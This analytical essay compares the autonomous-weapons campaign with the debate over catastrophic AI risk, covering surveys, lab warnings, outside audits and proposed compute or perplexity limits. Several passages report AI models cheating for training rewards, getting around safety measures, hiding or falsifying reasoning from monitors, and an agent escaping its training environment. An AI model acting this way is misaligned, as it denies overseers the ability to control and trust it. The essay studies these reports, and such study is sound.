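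Critics still dismiss catastrophic AI risk as science fiction. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* describes runaway AI as "a persistent trope of science fiction" and responds to a proposed treaty with "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Russia made much the same argument about autonomous weapons in 2017. The ban on blinding lasers shows that the argument is wrong as a general rule about treaties. But the laser negotiators could describe what they were banning, whereas nobody knows exactly what a superintelligent system would look like.

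The science-fiction charge recurs almost word for word, and critics have added a comparison to religion. *Big bang, low bar*, a journal article on how the public discusses risk, cites a 2023 Washington Post story in which critics said that claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research". Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a similar charge in 2026, after several Anthropic employees had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he accused AI companies of trying to summon "a digital God" and called the employees "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably".

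The comparison of AI risk warnings to religion probably spread because the people giving the warnings changed. Critics can easily tell a novelist or a physicist that he has watched too many films, but they can't say this as easily to someone who trains the models, though they can still call her a religious believer.

The label "doomer" has a similar effect. Campaigners could use "killer robots" to protect themselves from ridicule because the phrase described the weapons, whereas "doomer" describes the speaker and suggests a temperament more than an argument. Even people who warn about AI use the label to distance themselves from those who warn more loudly. Dario Amodei, for instance, has criticised "doomerism", by which he means thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way.

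Governments have taken up the subject despite the ridicule. By late 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*, officials had discussed existential risk from AI in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and Britain had held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, must have helped, because ministers could try it. Nothing comparable happened for autonomous weapons in the years when Human Rights Watch was turning ICRAC away.

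In some places, sceptics are now the ones who feel embarrassed. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, by an artist who works with AI's errors, describes policy meetings in which people who doubt the more dramatic claims apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't. This is one person's impression, but it resembles what campaigners told Carpenter about the years before 2012, with the sides reversed.

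### Who speaks for AI researchers

The Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the 2015 letter on weapons, published another in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024), but the laboratories did not pause. The letter also angered researchers who study the harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring and credit decisions. They thought it gave speculative dangers too much attention.

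The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, followed in May with its one-sentence statement on extinction. The statement was harder to attack because it contained so few claims. Ganascia and colleagues could pick apart the 2015 letter because it included predictions about what autonomous weapons would cost and who would use them. The 2023 statement was only a call for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. It did not explain how AI would cause extinction, and Bristow and colleagues list this among the critics' complaints about the whole AI safety movement.

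Some of the best-known people in the field disagreed with the signatories. Yann LeCun thinks the chance of a catastrophe is effectively zero. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the statement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of a catastrophe at 99 per cent.

In the weapons debate, the experts mostly had different specialties. Russell knew about software, Schmitt about the law and Scharre about the Pentagon, so a listener could often tell when one of them had strayed outside his subject. Credentials are less useful in the dispute over catastrophic AI risk, because LeCun and Hinton have much the same training. Neither side can settle a point by consulting established rules, as Schmitt did when he used the law of war to correct Human Rights Watch about indiscriminate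 weapons. In 2015 a reporter could set Ng, an AI researcher, against Musk and Hawking, but after Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, nobody could plausibly say that only outsiders were worried.

Field (2025) investigated the causes of the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 answers. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers.

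Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a real danger. In addition, 42 per cent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

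Field then asked how well people knew certain terms. Of those asked, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (His abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but by his own account that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) The people who knew these terms least were also the least concerned. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that misbehave, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

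Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. His data can't show this, because someone who thinks the danger is nonsense has little reason to learn the vocabulary of the research, so the lack of concern may come first. People who know the terms of astrology are probably also more likely to believe in it, but that doesn't make astrology true.

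The figures also come from few people. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15 per cent is roughly four of them. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

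Field ran one test that could separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each person one of four texts. Three warned about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention catastrophe. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to attribute the shift to the reading. The test was weak, since the excerpts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past them.

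A sceptic could also use the survey to argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, including some of its more difficult methods. Schmitt had similarly said that people who trusted in a man in the loop hadn't experienced the fog of war. Some of Field's respondents also raised objections that knowing a term like "instrumental convergence" wouldn't answer. One criticised forecasts that only extend a trend, because extending Moore's law the same way would eventually imply transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics.

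Larger surveys show how widely researchers disagree but don't explain why. Field cites an AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers, in which about 40 per cent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. All of these answers are forecasts about systems that nobody has built, and a majority of forecasters can be wrong.

### Whom the warnings help

Opponents of the Campaign accused it of scare tactics, but probably few people suspected that Human Rights Watch would profit from autonomous weapons. People who warn about catastrophic AI risk are often suspected of having a financial motive, because some of them sell AI.

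Bristow and colleagues describe how warnings of catastrophic AI risk could help a company. The warnings make its products sound powerful, which is good for publicity, hiring and raising money. They can lead to expensive rules that large companies can afford and small competitors can't. They can also let a company appear to welcome regulation while lawmakers ignore its use of copyrighted work or personal data. Bristow and colleagues add that well-meaning academics may serve these interests unintentionally, but readers can't check this claim because its reference is one of several they withheld to protect individuals.

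Even if all of this is true, the warnings could still be sincere. Bengio and many other signatories don't run AI companies. Newport, who thinks the danger of superintelligence is a fairy tale, has come to believe the companies mean what they say. He suspects commercial pressure plays some part, but the more he talks to people connected to the companies, the more he thinks futurist beliefs explain the companies' irresponsible behaviour, which in his view makes them more dangerous.

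Sceptics can also have motives. From the 1950s, tobacco companies responded to evidence about cancer by encouraging doubt, and oil companies later did the same about the climate. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could copy them by promoting doubts that respected researchers already express honestly. Academics have had a different reason to play down grand claims, since the British government cut AI funding in the 1970s after the field failed to deliver what its early enthusiasts had promised. None of this shows that Ng or LeCun was insincere. A possible motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

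Bristow and colleagues record, among other complaints, that the AI safety side fabricated a story about an AI that tried to eliminate its operator. This is presumably Colonel Hamilton's story of the simulated drone, which people worried about AI repeated but did not invent.

The charge that talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts from more pressing problems is easier to test. In 2017, Ng told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business that hype about evil AI was whitewashing a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs. In June 2023, a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today.

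Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, they rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. The third experiment used all three measures.

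The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

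In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was not significant either. The drop in the second experiment could have been chance, so the evidence for distraction is weak.

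When Emma Hoes announced her results, she referred to the existential danger as "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the phrase obnoxious but pointed out that any bias she had ran against her findings.

The experiments measured what people said immediately after reading a few headlines. Critics also worry about money and officials' time, which, unlike concern, are limited. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that the AI safety movement has recruited more students and placed more sympathisers in government than researchers on bias have. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show whether anyone lost a grant as a result. Carpenter's surveys on killer robots didn't include officials either.

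Attention doesn't necessarily lead to action, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organisations that want better rules for AI, argue that messages about extinction have not kept people mobilised, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found more concern when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a headline can raise people's estimate of a danger without leading them to write to their representatives.

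The charge of hidden motive recurs in the AI dispute in a changed form. Critics of the weapons campaign said it exaggerated, while critics of AI warnings say that people profit from exaggerating, and some of those giving the warnings do stand to profit.

### Warnings from the people building it

In the autonomous weapons debate, the loudest warnings came from people who didn't make weapons, though there were exceptions among insiders, such as Roger Carr and General Selva. By contrast, many of the warnings about catastrophic AI risk now come from the companies that make the technology.

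Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed those models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

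Two technical problems particularly worried them. The companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets a reward when it passes a test. A more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

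These are reports of how existing systems behave, so the science-fiction charge doesn't fit them well. But Mills's sources are unnamed, and "many employees" could mean a large minority or a few dozen people out of thousands. A reporter who looks for worried staff will find them. The officers who described Lavender were unnamed too, and it took eight months for other reporting to support part of their account. One version of the hidden-motive charge also fits, because a leak that a company's secret models are too powerful to release is excellent advertising for them. But the sources also said they feared executives would put profit before safety, which a publicity department would not want in the story.

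OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

People who agree on the facts still draw different lessons from them. Mills lists a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, among the shocking incidents caused by unreleased models. Newport discusses the same attack, which happened during an OpenAI experiment in the summer of 2026. He thinks OpenAI badly wanted a good result on a hacking test, so it took a fairly common kind of program, removed its restrictions and ran many copies in a poorly isolated environment. He sees this as negligence, like putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway. An employee who fears that companies will lose control of the models could agree with all of this, because haste is one of the ways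 she expects them to lose it.

### A warning that cost something

People who say their own product may be catastrophic invite the question of why they keep building it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answered that the danger depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and is not a fixed probability. The essay appeared on 30 November, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that Amodei presented it as a sequel to a September essay that called for slower development.

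Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

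No insider in the weapons debate is known to have postponed a weapon for such a reason. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven comes closest, but its employees forced that decision. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's paragraph on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Sacrifices like these make it harder to believe that the warnings are only marketing.

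Others thought the delay was too small to matter much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might develop, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, perhaps partly because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. The project's forecasters think that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China, while Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was frustrated that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

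Some of Amodei's critics now think his fear is foolish, while others think he isn't afraid enough. Neither group can easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders have been able to check some of the company's other claims. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning models pursuing aims their makers didn't intend, was low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its assessment on 20 October.

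Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

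Human Rights Watch's argument that weapons couldn't recognise civilians weakened as software improved. METR's reassurance has the same weakness because it depends on the models staying limited. It covered models from July, while the employees who spoke to Mills in November were worried about newer, more powerful ones, so METR's account and theirs don't conflict.

The check was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part of it. They say it removed nothing. In response to its feedback, they made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved some of their methodology, but did not change their conclusions.

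In November METR published two more assessments, for which Anthropic had shared much more data. They concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can check it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That disagreement counts against the suspicion that METR, as an outside reviewer, simply approves what a company tells it.

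For the other assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this at the top and lists the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

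The weapons debate had little of this kind. The US Government Accountability Office did criticise the Pentagon's target database, but the public has had to trust the Pentagon about how it reviews autonomous weapons. Readers also couldn't look up the Pentagon talking points that Schmitt and Thurnher cited. METR's readers can't see the evidence either, but they know it exists, roughly what it concerns, and that someone outside the company has looked at it.

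## What AI safety advocates took from the weapons campaign

About three years after *Slaughterbots*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that governing autonomous weapons was practice for governing advanced AI. He was speaking to effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He expected them to be sceptical. Many of them worried about catastrophic AI risk, but he had the impression that some saw autonomous weapons as a problem for others to work on.

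With both autonomous weapons and advanced AI, Aguirre wrote, a country that fears falling behind has a reason to neglect safety, and people may be unable to predict or stop what the software does. Early systems are dangerous because they work poorly, and later ones because they are capable. Governments will have to make agreements with rivals they distrust, and Aguirre doubted that the institutions for this would appear quickly once advanced AI arrived. Bodies that already write principles for AI, such as the OECD, usually leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they give diplomats no practice in negotiating the hardest issues.

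He also thought weapons were the easiest place to begin, because most AI researchers opposed them, the public disliked them and no strong industry was lobbying for them yet. One reader replied that arms companies could easily start lobbying, and that military powers would find it easier to agree on civilian AI or the internet. Aguirre answered that an agreement would be a useful precedent only if it covered something armies cared about.

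### Lives saved and lives risked

The same reader thought that a ban might lead to more deaths. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. Aguirre was more worried about a much larger war. He used estimates that a nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and that the chance of one in the next few decades was between 0.5 and 20 per cent. If autonomous weapons made such a war a tenth more likely, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and 150 million.

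The critic accepted much of this but thought a tenth was too pessimistic. The middle of Aguirre's ranges, roughly four billion deaths and a 10 per cent chance, gives 400 million expected deaths. On those figures, if the weapons raised the risk of nuclear war by only about a sixth of one per cent of its present level, the added expected deaths would cancel out the 650,000 lives saved. Nobody can estimate a change that small, or even be sure of its direction. The critic suggested that incidents might escalate less often if the first losses were machines. The calculation explains why Aguirre cared more about escalation than about accuracy, but it can't show that a ban would save lives.

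Aguirre also estimated the cost of the swarm that Russell had described to diplomats. If factories could make small armed drones for $100 each, half of them worked and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. The critic replied that drones that cheap fly only about 100 metres and that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any moment. Aguirre called this highly speculative, which was fair, but his $100 figure was also a guess, because the factories didn't exist.

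### Which comes first, the rule or the campaign

Other readers wanted to know what a treaty would say. One thought that requiring a human in the loop would prevent almost nothing, because someone in an office could press "confirm" every time without understanding the machine's choices. This reader wanted campaigners to write a workable proposal before organising a campaign, and feared that a useless treaty would use up governments' goodwill towards regulating AI. The reader also thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that advanced AI would first come from scientific or commercial work, where a treaty about war might not help.

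Another critic, who thought most regulation did more harm than good, objected to the Future of Life Institute's viral films and strong rhetoric. He argued that people who came to distrust the institute over weapons would also distrust what it said about advanced AI.

Aguirre doubted that goodwill was limited, since each agreement sets a precedent for the next. He pointed out that armies would have some policy on these weapons whether or not anyone helped to write it. He also said that when his institute brought experts together to discuss what could be done, they came up with plenty of good ideas.

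The first critic was right about the human in the loop. By their own account, officers approved Lavender's names in about 20 seconds each, which is much the same as pressing "confirm". But the stalled weapons talks don't seem to have used up governments' goodwill, since Britain held its AI summit at Bletchley Park while the talks were still going on. There is also little sign yet that people have learned from the weapons talks how to govern advanced AI, which was Aguirre's main hope.

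The advice to write the rule first also looks sensible in hindsight, because the Campaign began in 2013 and diplomats agreed on a description of the weapons only in 2026. However, ICRAC's scientists had been thinking about rules since 2009, and for several years no large organisation would listen to them. Together, these facts suggest that the proposal and the campaign need each other and that waiting to perfect either one has drawbacks, though neither side in the argument drew that conclusion.

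### What Russell gave up on

Russell published his own lessons in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022. He first followed what he called the standard policy script, giving dozens of presentations, taking part in hundreds of interviews and media events, and leading a delegation of scientists to the White House. When presentations were not enough, he helped organise the 2015 open letter, which even the Financial Times supported. He concluded that in arms control, arguments on the merits play "at best a secondary role" and can even hurt the cause.

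He had already stopped relying on moral arguments in 2015, when he appealed to governments' self-interest, but that had not persuaded the Americans or the British either. By 2019 he thought it was unhelpful to keep restating his position more forcefully to opponents who had all the power, so he joined the private meeting at Tegmark's house, which included opponents of a ban. The discussion seemed to make no progress until the participants turned to compromises. They ended with at least a specific rule to consider, which the public campaign had struggled to produce.

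But no government adopted the rule, and Russell judged in 2022 that advocacy, public outreach and small meetings of experts had all "yielded little progress so far". Because none of these methods worked, it is difficult to learn from the campaign which one does. Any of them might have succeeded if the CCW had not let a single state block a decision.

Russell expected diplomats to move to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and a year later they began to. His precedent was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after talks elsewhere had failed. The precedent is discouraging because the treaty is still not in force. Several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have never done so. Russell also wanted professional societies to take a position, starting with the 400,000-member Institute of Electrical and Electronics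 Engineers.

### Inside institutions or out on the street

The founders of robotics and AI companies published their letter to the CCW in August 2017. The same day, an effective altruist who had recently begun to worry about advanced AI published a blog post, *Does AI Safety Need More of a Grassroots?* He feared that governments would reject a ban and wondered whether experts needed public pressure behind them. A commenter warned that a mass movement might antagonise AI researchers, that the danger was hard to explain to newcomers, and that a young field could still learn more from research. The blogger found the last point plausible. He thought it might make sense to support the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots straight away but hold off on a mass movement about advanced AI.

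Activists held off campaigning until 2023, after ChatGPT came out. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands that year, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. It organises lawful street protests and encourages people to write to their representatives. ControlAI, a British organisation, mostly briefs legislators about the risk of extinction from AI, often one at a time, and asks them to publicly support binding rules.

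ControlAI's results are easier to count. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. But backbenchers risk little by signing, and the government had still not introduced the law on such systems that Labour had promised before the 2024 election. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 over the safety information for a new model. That August it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI was therefore lobbying as well as protesting, and the two methods may have helped each other.

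A researcher who had joined AI protests looked at cases in which society restrained a technology, spending a few hours on each, and estimated how much protests had raised the chance of that outcome. The estimate was 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's near-halt on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, but only 5 to 15 for Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons. These figures are rough guesses, and looking only at technologies that were restrained leaves out most of the protests that achieved nothing.

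One reader objected that none of those movements had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or governments that thought they were in a race. The researcher replied that a 2010 law extending the life of Germany's nuclear plants was expected to bring their owners about €73 billion in extra profits, and the government reversed it anyway.

The researcher also concluded that movements do best if they organise before an event that shocks the public. Opponents of genetically modified crops had been organising since the 1980s and could use the events of 1997 and 1998. The weapons campaign suggests that organising early is not always enough. The Campaign had been running for eight years when the UN's account of the Kargu-2 in Libya became news in 2021, and the Review Conference that December still refused to negotiate.

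In late 2026 some AI companies began to propose limits themselves. Protesters had asked for something similar since 2023, but OpenAI cites its own experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company says it paused work on its strongest models in September because one of its agents had got out of the isolated environment used for its training. Constantin also lists earlier calls that OpenAI's proposal built on, including one in July that involved 1,134 employees of AI companies. The protests may also have contributed, but the incident and pressure from staff are better documented causes.

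### A limit that someone can measure

The weight limit that Russell's group discussed had a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. Russian diplomats saw that it could start an arms race and called a conference, where states renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. That limit separated bullets from artillery shells, so no army had to give up its artillery, and anyone with a scale could tell whether a captured round was legal.

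The number has not held perfectly. Aircraft cannon fire explosive shells that weigh about 100 grams, and lawyers now treat the ban mainly as a rule against using exploding bullets on people. Russell says it still holds "at least approximately".

A minimum weight for drones would make Russell's swarm much harder to move. A large shipping container can carry about 26 tonnes, so it could carry a million drones only if each weighed 26 grams or less. If a treaty set the minimum at 5 kilograms, the same container could carry only about 5,000. But the group wanted to ban only small weapons that choose their own human targets, and armies use small piloted drones by the million. An inspector could not tell from the weight of a one-kilogram armed drone whether it was autonomous.

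Russell did not apply the 400-gram rule to AI models, so the comparison here is an inference. The rule worked because weight is easy to check, hard to fake and closely related to what the projectile does. It also let the signatories keep the weapons they valued most. People who want to limit AI have been looking for a number with the same advantages.

#### Counting operations

Regulators first set thresholds by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, made companies report models trained with more than 10^26. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need roughly three months to perform 10^26 operations. A data centre of that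 size is hard to hide, and inspectors could estimate the compute used from the number of chips and how long they ran.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Biden's reporting rule would have missed them. On LessWrong, backslashN called this "really bad news" for proposed treaties that depend on checking compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). If a dangerous model needs fewer chips than inspectors watch for, someone could train it in a data centre that nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had said "most", so the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, had probably used more.

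A gram of explosive does only a little more damage now than it did a century ago, but the same amount of compute produces a better model each year as developers improve their methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 10^25 by 2029. Regulators would have to keep lowering their limit until it covered the computers of universities and ordinary companies.

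#### Scoring predictions

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how good a trained model is instead of how much work went into it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen, so lower is better. If a model always narrows the next token to two equally likely options, its perplexity is 2, and if it narrows it to ten, its perplexity is 10. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

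Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he is using natural logarithms. He proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

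Developers watch the loss fall while a model trains, so they could stop before crossing a limit, but they can run most tests of dangerous abilities only after the model exists. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

However, the scores are not yet comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 90 each. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss is 0.69 per token. If the other splits it into 180, its loss is 0.5 per token, and its model appears far beyond Pachocki's window although it predicts no better. The companies could fix this by calculating loss per word or character on an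 agreed set of test passages.

Kaplan raised more serious objections, arguing that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and, if limited, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of the first problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. It would also have encouraged the kind of training in which models learn to cheat for rewards.

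Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, noted that a perplexity limit could be gamed. For example, someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text worse and so look weaker than it was. They still thought a limit would do some good because it at least involves a concrete number, but they preferred other ways of slowing down. They said Pachocki had already acknowledged several of the difficulties, including that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

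Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the measure eight days after Pachocki's proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The 1868 declaration also had no inspectors or penalties, but its signatories had agreed on a numerical limit.

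#### Logging the chips

Larsen himself co-wrote one of the alternatives, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which would limit how much of its computing a company may use to make models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and why, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

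Somebody would still have to decide which research counts. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to this question, which is probably familiar to diplomats who have spent a decade debating the word "autonomous".

Russell's article gives a reason to avoid numerical limits. He thought that bans on chemical and biological weapons had been effective partly because they were morally simple. Armies may not use irritant gas in war, even though police in many countries may use it. A weight limit gives up that simplicity, because it allows machines to kill people and restricts only size. Applied to AI, this would favour a plain prohibition like the one PauseAI wants over a carefully chosen score. But whereas an inspector can identify a chemical in a laboratory, nobody knows in advance which training run would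 produce a superintelligence, so even a plain prohibition would need some test for when to stop.

### Where the comparison breaks

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American government laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI researchers should help invent ways to verify agreements. They repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. Autonomous weapons are closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, because armies order them and a government can decide to give them up. AI companies, by contrast, earn billions of dollars a year selling their models to the public, and each improvement brings in customers.

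A handful of chief executives could reach an agreement in weeks, while the CCW has debated autonomous weapons for years. But a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why OpenAI says the rules must be shared. Competition law might also prevent rivals from agreeing to delay their products.

An autonomous weapon does little harm until someone deploys it, so a treaty banning its use can prevent deaths. An advanced AI system might do damage while its developers are still training or testing it, as OpenAI's escaped agent suggests. A rule about use would then come too late. But the risk of losing control strengthens the appeal to self-interest that Russell tried in Geneva. The Americans and the British could reasonably expect their own autonomous weapons to hurt mainly their enemies. A government that believed it might lose control of its own AI would have a reason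 to stop regardless of what its rivals did, but it would have to believe the warning first. Both points are inferences from the weapons debate, not lessons that Russell or Aguirre stated.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons also had an existing forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It had members, a timetable and earlier protocols to copy, although its consensus rule later blocked the campaigners. Advocates of limits on AI have no equivalent. Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September 2026, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

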